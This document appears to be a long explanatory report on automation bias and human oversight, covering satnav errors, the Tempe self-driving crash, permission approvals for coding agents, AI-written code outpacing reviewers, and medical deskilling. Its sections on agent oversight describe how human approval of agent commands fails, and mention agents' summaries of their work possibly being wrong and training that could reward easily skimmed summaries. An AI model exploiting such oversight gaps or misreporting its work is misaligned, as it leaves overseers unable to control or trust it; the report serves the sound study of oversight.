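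People can drive past a warning sign even when a lot is at stake. In Wingate, North Carolina, residents described an ambulance that kept driving up a gravel road marked "Dead End Private Road" because its navigation system sent it there. Someone eventually led it around by another route. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* reports that a journalist tested the route and got the same directions from Google Maps. Unlike Paxson, the crew had evidence against the route, although an ambulance crew cannot stop to study every sign and emergencies sometimes require using private roads.

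Other cases are harder to classify. In December 2024, three friends in northern India followed Google Maps onto a track beside a canal, where their car reached a broken bridge and fell 15 feet into the dry bed. They could see that the track was poor, but that was not evidence that the bridge ahead was broken. If the break was visible from a distance, they ignored evidence against the route, but if a bend hid it, their case is closer to Paxson's.

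### Looking at the screen instead of the road

Distraction was involved in 21 of the 44 fatal incidents in Lin and colleagues' collection. In five of those 21, the driver was using a feature that the journey did not require. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The device contributed to that death by distracting the driver, not by giving bad advice, and looking down for the same few seconds to find a radio station could have had the same result. Nearly half of the fatal incidents may therefore be mainly cases of distracted driving.

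Lin and colleagues found a statistically significant association between distraction and more serious incidents. This is plausible because a distracted driver may not brake, but reporting may also explain part of the association. Police investigate deaths more thoroughly than minor collisions, so a journalist writing about a death is more likely to learn that the driver was adjusting the device.

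Distraction and misplaced trust can occur together, and may have done so in Samut Sakhon, Thailand, where an 83-year-old woman drove her car up a narrow U-turn bridge meant only for motorcycles and scraped both sides on the railings. She told police that she had turned on her navigation because she did not know the area, that she mistook the ramp for an ordinary one, and that she had not noticed the signs. Thai PBS World's *GPS leads driver onto motorcycle-only U-turn bridge in Samut Sakhon* attributes this to distraction. She was distracted if she was looking at the screen, but if she was watching the road and did not read the signs because she was relying on the device for the route, her mistake was much closer to automation bias.

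A local vendor told the broadcaster that hers was the fourth car to drive onto that bridge. When several drivers make the same mistake in the same place, the layout is probably at fault, and some of them might have made it without a navigation device. The same applies to a junction that Lin and colleagues show in a photograph, where a freeway ramp runs directly beside a railway track. A driver there at night heard an instruction to turn right and turned onto the track. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, after the driver had jumped out. The instruction was correct but too simple for the junction, because both the ramp and the track were on the right.

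### Following a robot through smoke

News reports leave out the people who refused bad directions, so it takes an experiment to include them. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes one with a robot guide and a simulated fire. Each volunteer first followed the robot to a meeting room. The robot led half of the 26 people in the main experiment there efficiently, but with the other half it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles.

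While the volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The volunteer came out to find the same robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The door everyone had entered through was also available and marked with exit signs. All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

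The researchers had expected the robot's earlier mistake to make people less willing to follow it. In their previous studies, which used computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suggested that under the pressure of an alarm the robot may have become an authority figure, so people followed it much as they would a fire warden. Calm, on-screen tests of trust may therefore underestimate how much people will rely on a guide when they are frightened and in a hurry.

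All 26 people followed the robot, but it isn't clear that this was an error. They had no evidence that the back exit was blocked. The smoke might well have meant that the fire was near the front, and a robot that is bad at finding meeting rooms could still find the exits. Their position was closer to Paxson's than to that of the driver on the Seattle tracks, although, unlike him, they had seen their guide fail once and had a familiar way out.

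In a smaller follow-up that supplied the missing evidence, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway and no visible exit. Two tried to get into the room, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left by the way they had come in. By the strict definition, only the two who tried to enter the room made an error of commission. The two who waited did not follow the robot's direction, but they did not look for an exit either, which could have been just as dangerous in a real fire. Six people are too few to show much about how a crowd would behave.

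Laboratory volunteers also have a reason to obey that drivers lack, since they know that researchers put the robot there and are unlikely to let it lead them into danger. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, and people might have followed anyone who seemed to know the way when there was smoke and an alarm was sounding.

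## Watching and approving: why attention leaves a system that usually works

Someone supervising an automated system may go months without the system making a mistake, whereas drivers following bad directions often have only seconds to notice the error.

Suppose a new operator checks everything the machine does. The machine seldom fails, so the operator nearly always finds that it was right, and each check takes effort that could have gone to other work. The operator begins to check less often or less carefully. Nothing bad happens, because the machine was right. When it does fail, the operator may not be looking, and even one who hears an alarm must first work out what the machine has been doing. Researchers call this being out of the loop. The operator has lost what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls situation awareness, the perception and understanding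 of what is going on. Bainbridge's plant operators tried to avoid this by coming in before their shift to get a feel for the process.

People pay less attention to a machine the more reliable it is. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites research in which people were worse at detecting the failures of systems that seldom failed. It also cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in which people oversaw an automated monitor while doing other tasks by hand. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant monitor missed more of its failures. Periods of low reliability remind people that a machine can fail, but designers can hardly make a machine worse from time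 to time to keep its operator alert.

### When skipping a check makes sense

A person can stop checking without being lazy or foolish. Take a programmer who must approve each command that an AI agent proposes to run. Suppose that one command in 1,000 would do serious damage, and that a careful check takes 30 seconds and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous commands. A check is worth making when

chance that the command is dangerous × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

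The two chances multiply to 0.0008, so the programmer would have to make 1,250 checks, more than ten hours of work, to catch one dangerous command. Suppose also that the programmer would lose an hour to repairs after a dangerous command, but the company would lose 100 hours, because the command destroys other people's work too.

| | Programmer | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a dangerous command runs | 1 hour | 100 hours |
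| Average saving from one check | 2.9 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Cost of one check | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The programmer loses about 27 seconds on every careful check, and a manager who counts finished work will notice only the lost time. But if the programmer skips 1,000 checks, the company saves about 8 hours of work and can expect to lose 80 hours. Nobody calculates this while working, but someone whose checks keep finding nothing is likely to drift towards skipping them.

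Sometimes carefully checking every command isn't worthwhile for the company either. If an automatic filter first removed nine in ten of the dangerous commands, a check would save the company about 29 seconds on average, slightly less than the check takes. A few dangerous commands would still reach the programmer, who would have even less reason to look for them.

The calculation covers only people who choose to check less. Others mean to check and find that their minds have wandered. Making individuals bear more of the loss might influence how much they choose to check, but it is less likely to keep their minds from wandering.

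### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it suppressed emergency braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take control. They had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, because its radar might have interfered with theirs. The design therefore depended on the operator when the software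 failed.

Video from inside the car shows that the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout. At one point she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the same stretch of road where the car later crashed. She was looking down again before the crash, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

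The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Phones distract ordinary drivers too, so her phone use alone does not prove complacency. But a driver who had to steer could hardly look down for 26.5 seconds and stay on the road. The automation made that possible, and 73 completed runs had presumably made it seem safe.

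Uber's managers similarly neglected their own monitoring. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company said that its spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Even so, its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the true number of violators could have been much higher.

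Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the first to watch the road. The programmer's company had more to lose than the programmer did, but in Tempe the company, too, could save money at someone else's expense, because the greatest loss fell on a pedestrian who had no say in how it staffed its cars.

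### When a correction takes work

Finding an error often creates more work, because the person who rejects a machine's answer must then supply a better one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tested how this affects people's checking. Its 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions was right. They believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

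Participants who had to type a correction let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent compared with 66). When the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The extra work therefore seems to have changed how much evidence people wanted before they called a figure wrong, like the shift in threshold in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. People may have looked just as carefully, and some may have noticed an error but let it pass to avoid the typing. Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak, although in their summary they state more strongly that requiring corrections reduced engagement. The task had only ten tables, and they suggest that the burden might have grown over a longer task. Everyone had AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how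 many errors the suggestions caused.

Two other results complicate the account of fading attention. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no difference to how well people checked the remaining seven. Three correct figures evidently did not make people complacent, though three is a very short run compared with 73 trips along the same road. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no clear effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but paying people more will not help them see errors they don't understand. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

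### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents have the newest supervisory role. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Until August 2026, its default setting required the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

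A perfect supervisor would approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were harmless, so that approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading. Only planted errors, such as Skitka's wrong directives, can show whether anyone is checking.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all requests, most of which are presumably harmless. If the two groups behave alike, people who have answered 50 requests either can barely tell a dangerous command from a routine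 one or have stopped trying.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent has another possible explanation. Testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared may have read little and clicked quickly from the start. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to compare the same people at different points, or show that the timing of the dangerous command did not depend on how fast they worked. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Still, the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so real users could refuse three times as often and still approve most of them.

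Many users have arranged to see fewer requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through automatically. Few of them allowed every command, but 43 per cent of users had a rule that allowed, for example, anything run with the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so such a rule permits almost everything, and a user who thinks of it as a narrow exception has given up more control than intended.

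Users reject plans far more often, so they have not stopped paying attention altogether. This fits the earlier calculation of whether checking is worth the effort, because a user objects to about four plans in ten, while the programmer in the example would have to read 1,250 commands to catch a dangerous one. But a user may reject a plan because it is wrong or because seeing it written out makes them want something different, so the 39 per cent is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch the dangerous ones.

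### Whether experienced users supervise better

Blockchain News reports, from figures Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. If approval simply wore people down, the experienced users should have intervened less.

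These users may have become better supervisors. A beginner who approves every command one at a time may never look at the work as a whole, while an expert lets the agent work, watches where it is heading, and stops it when it goes wrong. Senior colleagues supervise junior ones this way without being thought complacent.

However, interruptions would probably rise even if supervision did not improve. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request. With automatic approval, the user can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction. The Decoder lists more ambitious tasks, growing trust and product improvements among the reasons the agent works longer without a pause.

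The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Suppose the agent averages ten actions per turn for a new user and twenty for an experienced user. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9 per cent, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user about once every 222. The experienced user would then interrupt more often per turn but slightly less often per action.

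People who found the agent unreliable had probably given up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting than the typical new user, or better at using the agent, from the beginning. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by the Greek Courier, also notes that some users may turn on automatic approval as they get to know the agent just because they prefer it to the default setting, rather than because their trust has grown.

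The figures therefore rule out the simplest explanation, that people approve more and more and stop intervening altogether. But they measure how often people intervene, not how often intervention was needed. Researchers could plant harmful actions in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group stops. Anthropic planted such actions in a test with 1,053 people, but compared early and late requests within a session rather than new and experienced users.

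### More code than reviewers can read

Before a programmer's code goes into use, a colleague normally checks it. The programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code, and the colleague reads it, comments on it and approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

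The company reached its target after ten months. Developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
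|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the shares and the total started from the same months, for every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310, and the number without human review had risen ninefold to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. People reviewed more than before but could not keep up with the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

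Reviewers do not seem to have passed AI-written code because they trusted it more than their colleagues' work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review after the target was set. They also received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. The labelled pull requests may have been harder changes, which would need more discussion whoever wrote them. Even so, this looks more like a shortage of reviewers' time than automation bias towards a particular piece of code. The company also sent more work through automated review and, late in the period, began to approve some pull requests automatically, so part of the decline came from its policy rather than from any individual's loss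 of attention.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a different pattern in open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes to publicly available code through pull requests. Most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects approved these AI-assisted pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. One would expect the work of relative strangers to get more scrutiny, unless their changes were mostly small and routine.

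Less human review caused no visible harm at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had been a waste of time. But developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage.

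### Whether supervision wears out the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an AI agent makes people worse at supervising it, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and proposes that developers give the human supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers design agents. Users must get a task done while also judging whether each step is safe, foreseeing its consequences, and remembering the overall plan. The agent produces its reasoning, plans and exchanges with other programs faster than anyone can read them, and its summary of what it did may be wrong. People cope by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would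 do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible while they work, but people who rely on them check the agent mainly against what it has shown them or what a machine has tested.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries without checking them, training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would make careful checking even rarer. No experiment has yet shown the whole loop in agents, and the paper presents it as a risk.

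The test with planted commands suggests that approvals may be worth little as a training signal. The testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. Even if they had approved every safe one, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. A developer who treats such approvals as evidence of good behaviour mostly learns that the agent asked for permission.

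One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. The first point is convincing for commands that take effect at once, but less so for code waiting in a pull request, which a reviewer can read much like a search result. Experienced users also interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people adapt to some degree, though it doesn't establish whether they adapt well enough.

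The evidence that supervising AI does lasting harm is limited. Some of it comes from people who used chatbots to write essays, and some from programmers' accounts of how dull it is to watch an agent. The decline within a session in Anthropic's test is more relevant, but a person who stops reading after 50 requests may read carefully again the next morning. That kind of fatigue calls for a break or fewer requests, while lost skill would call for practice doing the work without AI.

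### Too little to do and too much to check

The operator in Tempe and the reviewers at the software company both missed things their employers were counting on them to catch, but for nearly opposite reasons. The operator was on a quiet road at night in a car that drove itself, with long stretches when she didn't need to act. The reviewers had twice as many pull requests as before and no more time to read them. An employer who calls both cases "inattention" may choose a remedy that makes one of them worse.

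A person with too little to do needs something to bring their attention back. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The operator in the driver's seat now had only the road and the system to watch. This removed a distraction but may also have made the job duller, so the second operator and the alerts mattered more. Neither measure would much help an overloaded code reviewer, who is already looking at the screen.

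A person with too much to check needs less work or more colleagues to share it. The measures that Mitchell and colleagues list include having an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together, and having a machine first test whatever does not need human judgement. These measures could harm a supervisor who already has too little to do, because they lengthen the time between decisions that require thought. Requiring reviewers to answer questions explaining each approval might make a bored operator more alert, but it would add to the workload of someone who is already behind.

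Permission requests for AI agents combine the two problems because they require many clicks and little thought. Cutting their number would save time, but it would restore attention only if a careful person would often refuse the requests that remained. If a programmer saw one request each working day instead of a hundred, and 999 in 1,000 were still harmless, it would take more than three years on average to catch a dangerous one, even if the programmer checked every request carefully.

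## Why experience with a system does not correct misplaced trust

People who use a system every day sometimes find out where it goes wrong and adjust. For example, a driver whose satnav doesn't know about a new roundabout soon learns to ignore it there.

To learn this way, a person has to see how a decision turned out while they still remember how they made it. They have to be able to tell whether a bad result came from the system's advice, bad luck or their own mistake. They also need some idea of what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. The driver at the roundabout gets all of this within seconds. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the system left unmarked may not find out for two years, if ever, and by then can't tell whether the cause was the missing mark or their own tiredness. A run of early successes, like the one in the mammography experiment, can also mislead people.

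### How following advice removes the comparison

Suppose an AI system sorts 60 patients into 30 who should respond well to a drug and 30 who should not. The sorting is worthless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 20 per cent recover without it. A doctor who trusts the system treats only the first 30. About 21 of them recover, compared with about 6 of the others. The doctor's own decisions produced the whole difference, but it makes the system seem to have been right. The doctor could discover the mistake only by treating some of the patients marked as unsuitable, and a doctor who trusts the system has no reason to do that.

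In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) put 223 physicians in a similar position but let them choose whom to treat. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

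The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked in either experiment. It worked equally well for both types in the first, with 105 physicians, and worked for neither in the second, with 118 others.

| | Experiment 1, high sensitivity | Experiment 1, low sensitivity | Experiment 2, high sensitivity | Experiment 2, low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
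| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The label had a large effect on whom the physicians treated (effect sizes of 0.91 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second) and a somewhat smaller effect on their ratings of the drug (0.70 and 0.69). The effect size here is the average difference between the two labels divided by the standard deviation of that difference across physicians.

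At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but about 14 of the others. Anyone who counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right. The useful comparison was among treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels. Even this comparison was weak, because the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Equal recovery rates among so few patients could still hide a real difference of more than 25 percentage points. A physician who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably still have half believed it at the end.

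Small numbers do much less to explain the physicians' error in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug. Physicians rated the drug at about 70 for "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments, although it raised the recovery rate by 50 points in the first and had no effect in the second. Since 70 per cent of treated patients recovered in both, many physicians may have judged the drug by its apparent successes and ignored the patients who got better without it. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, and note that it arises easily when people use a treatment often and recoveries are common.

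Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, and they gave it an average of 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 patients. The labels influenced treatment decisions about as much among physicians who gave lower ratings as among those who gave higher ones. Asking doctors whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how far they follow it.

The physicians were anonymous members of an online survey panel, and Vinas and colleagues had to take their word that they were doctors. They had none of the information a doctor would normally use, such as a patient's history. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, so they may have assumed it had. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and a few dozen patients would rarely be reason enough. That is a fair defence of their treatment decisions, but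 it doesn't explain why physicians who had watched 60 patients believed that a useless drug worked.

Neither experiment had a group without labels or a group with labels from a human specialist. However, the same team had earlier found the same pattern among lay internet users who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. The problem therefore seems to come more from how people learn from cases they have selected themselves than from any special respect for machines.

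### Repeating the system's errors after it has gone

The physicians had to piece their evidence together from many patients, but participants in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) could see the AI's mistakes directly. They looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. The AI got 50 of the 60 pictures right but was wrong on all ten in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark.

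In the second of three experiments, people working alone misclassified 6 per cent of these ten pictures, while people with the AI misclassified 35 per cent. Both groups then classified more pictures without help. Those who had worked alone got 5 per cent of the same type wrong, and those who had previously had the AI got 18 per cent wrong. In the third experiment, the error rate was 37 per cent with the AI and 33 per cent after its removal. Another group in that experiment first classified forty pictures alone. This successful practice gave them no visible protection, as their error rate rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent when they began using the AI.

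In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those who used the AI said they had noticed it make mistakes, as did 81 per cent of participants in the third. Yet participants made errors more often as they went on working with it. In the second experiment, those who made the most errors also thought the AI most accurate, so noticing its mistakes probably helped some people, but this relationship did not appear in the third.

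People may have kept making the errors because they had learned a false rule from the AI, or because they were slow to resume looking carefully. Vicente and Matute included some pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of these five pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it. This suggests that the errors came at least partly from a learned rule. The paper describes the influence as long-term, but the participants moved straight from one phase to the next, so the influence could have faded within a day.

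Some evidence suggests that such influence extends beyond this task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased in several domains. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a case study of clinicians who seemed to have unintentionally adopted an AI model's criteria. In their own experiments, warnings about AI errors reduced the effect, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

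### The Polish colonoscopy study

Experience with a system can also weaken a person's own skill through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. Bainbridge warned about this in plant operators. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

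*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

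The adenoma detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

However, other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers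 had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to identify the cause. They also did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before the system arrived, though that difference could be chance. Heavier workloads or different patients could have lowered the detection rate on days with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas themselves, and the system made up for only about half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who work without it in those trials have also been using it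 on other patients.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study under the same title, propose "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors with a reliable detection system spend less effort scanning for growths and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They would then be worse at one task and perhaps better at others, which becomes dangerous only if the system is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the study did not measure the other tasks. It did find that the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, at about six per 100, although such small numbers could easily hide a change.

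In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, three of the study's authors described their work as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive finding. Sánchez likewise concludes that the evidence does not show how large or lasting any such harm is.

### What happened when doctors stopped using AI

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI system. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

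| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the system, but neither group's detection rate after it was removed differed significantly from the rate before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with an uncertainty range from 0.76 to 1.12. That range includes a modest loss, but the Polish estimate of 0.69 falls just below it, to the extent that the two measures are comparable.

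The trials may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm could be temporary. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen may search less actively on a day without them, then recover the habit of searching once the marks are gone for good. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the system than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The inexperienced doctors kept learning throughout, and the average first-phase and last-phase examinations were almost a year and a half apart, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

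Some studies point the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Systems that point out growths may teach beginners what to look for but lead experienced doctors to search less.

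### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Drivers who follow turn-by-turn directions get little practice in planning a route or remembering landmarks. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their own way. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The heavier users did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which suggests that they didn't turn to GPS because they got lost easily, though people can misjudge their own sense of direction. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime, but 13 people are too few to establish that GPS was the cause.

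A driver whose mental map has faded is less able to notice that a route makes no sense, so the device seems more trustworthy than before even though it has not changed.

### The loop between weaker skill and stronger reliance

Suppose a system that advises a doctor is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. A doctor who recognises eight of these errors will think the system is right 92 per cent of the time. If the doctor loses skill and recognises only four, the system will seem to be right 96 per cent of the time. The doctor now sees less reason to check, so they could check less, get less practice and lose more skill.

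The loop is not inevitable. A doctor who has lost skill will also disagree with more of the system's correct answers, which could make the system look worse to the doctor. The loop therefore occurs only if the doctor gives way in those disagreements. Other evidence, such as a biopsy result, can also reveal system errors that the doctor no longer recognises.

Researchers have evidence of very uneven quality for parts of the loop, and none of the studies discussed here followed the same people through all of it. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers suggests that people search slightly less when a system helps them. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists caught the fewest wrong suggestions, which fits the idea that less skilled people miss more errors. But that experiment compared beginners with veterans, and a veteran who has lost practice may still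 recognise things that a beginner has never seen. The evidence that less practice leads to less skill comes largely from the disputed Polish study and from small studies such as the one of GPS users. Vicente and Matute's participants did rely more on the AI over time, following its errors more as they went on, but only within a single session and on a task that they could still do well.

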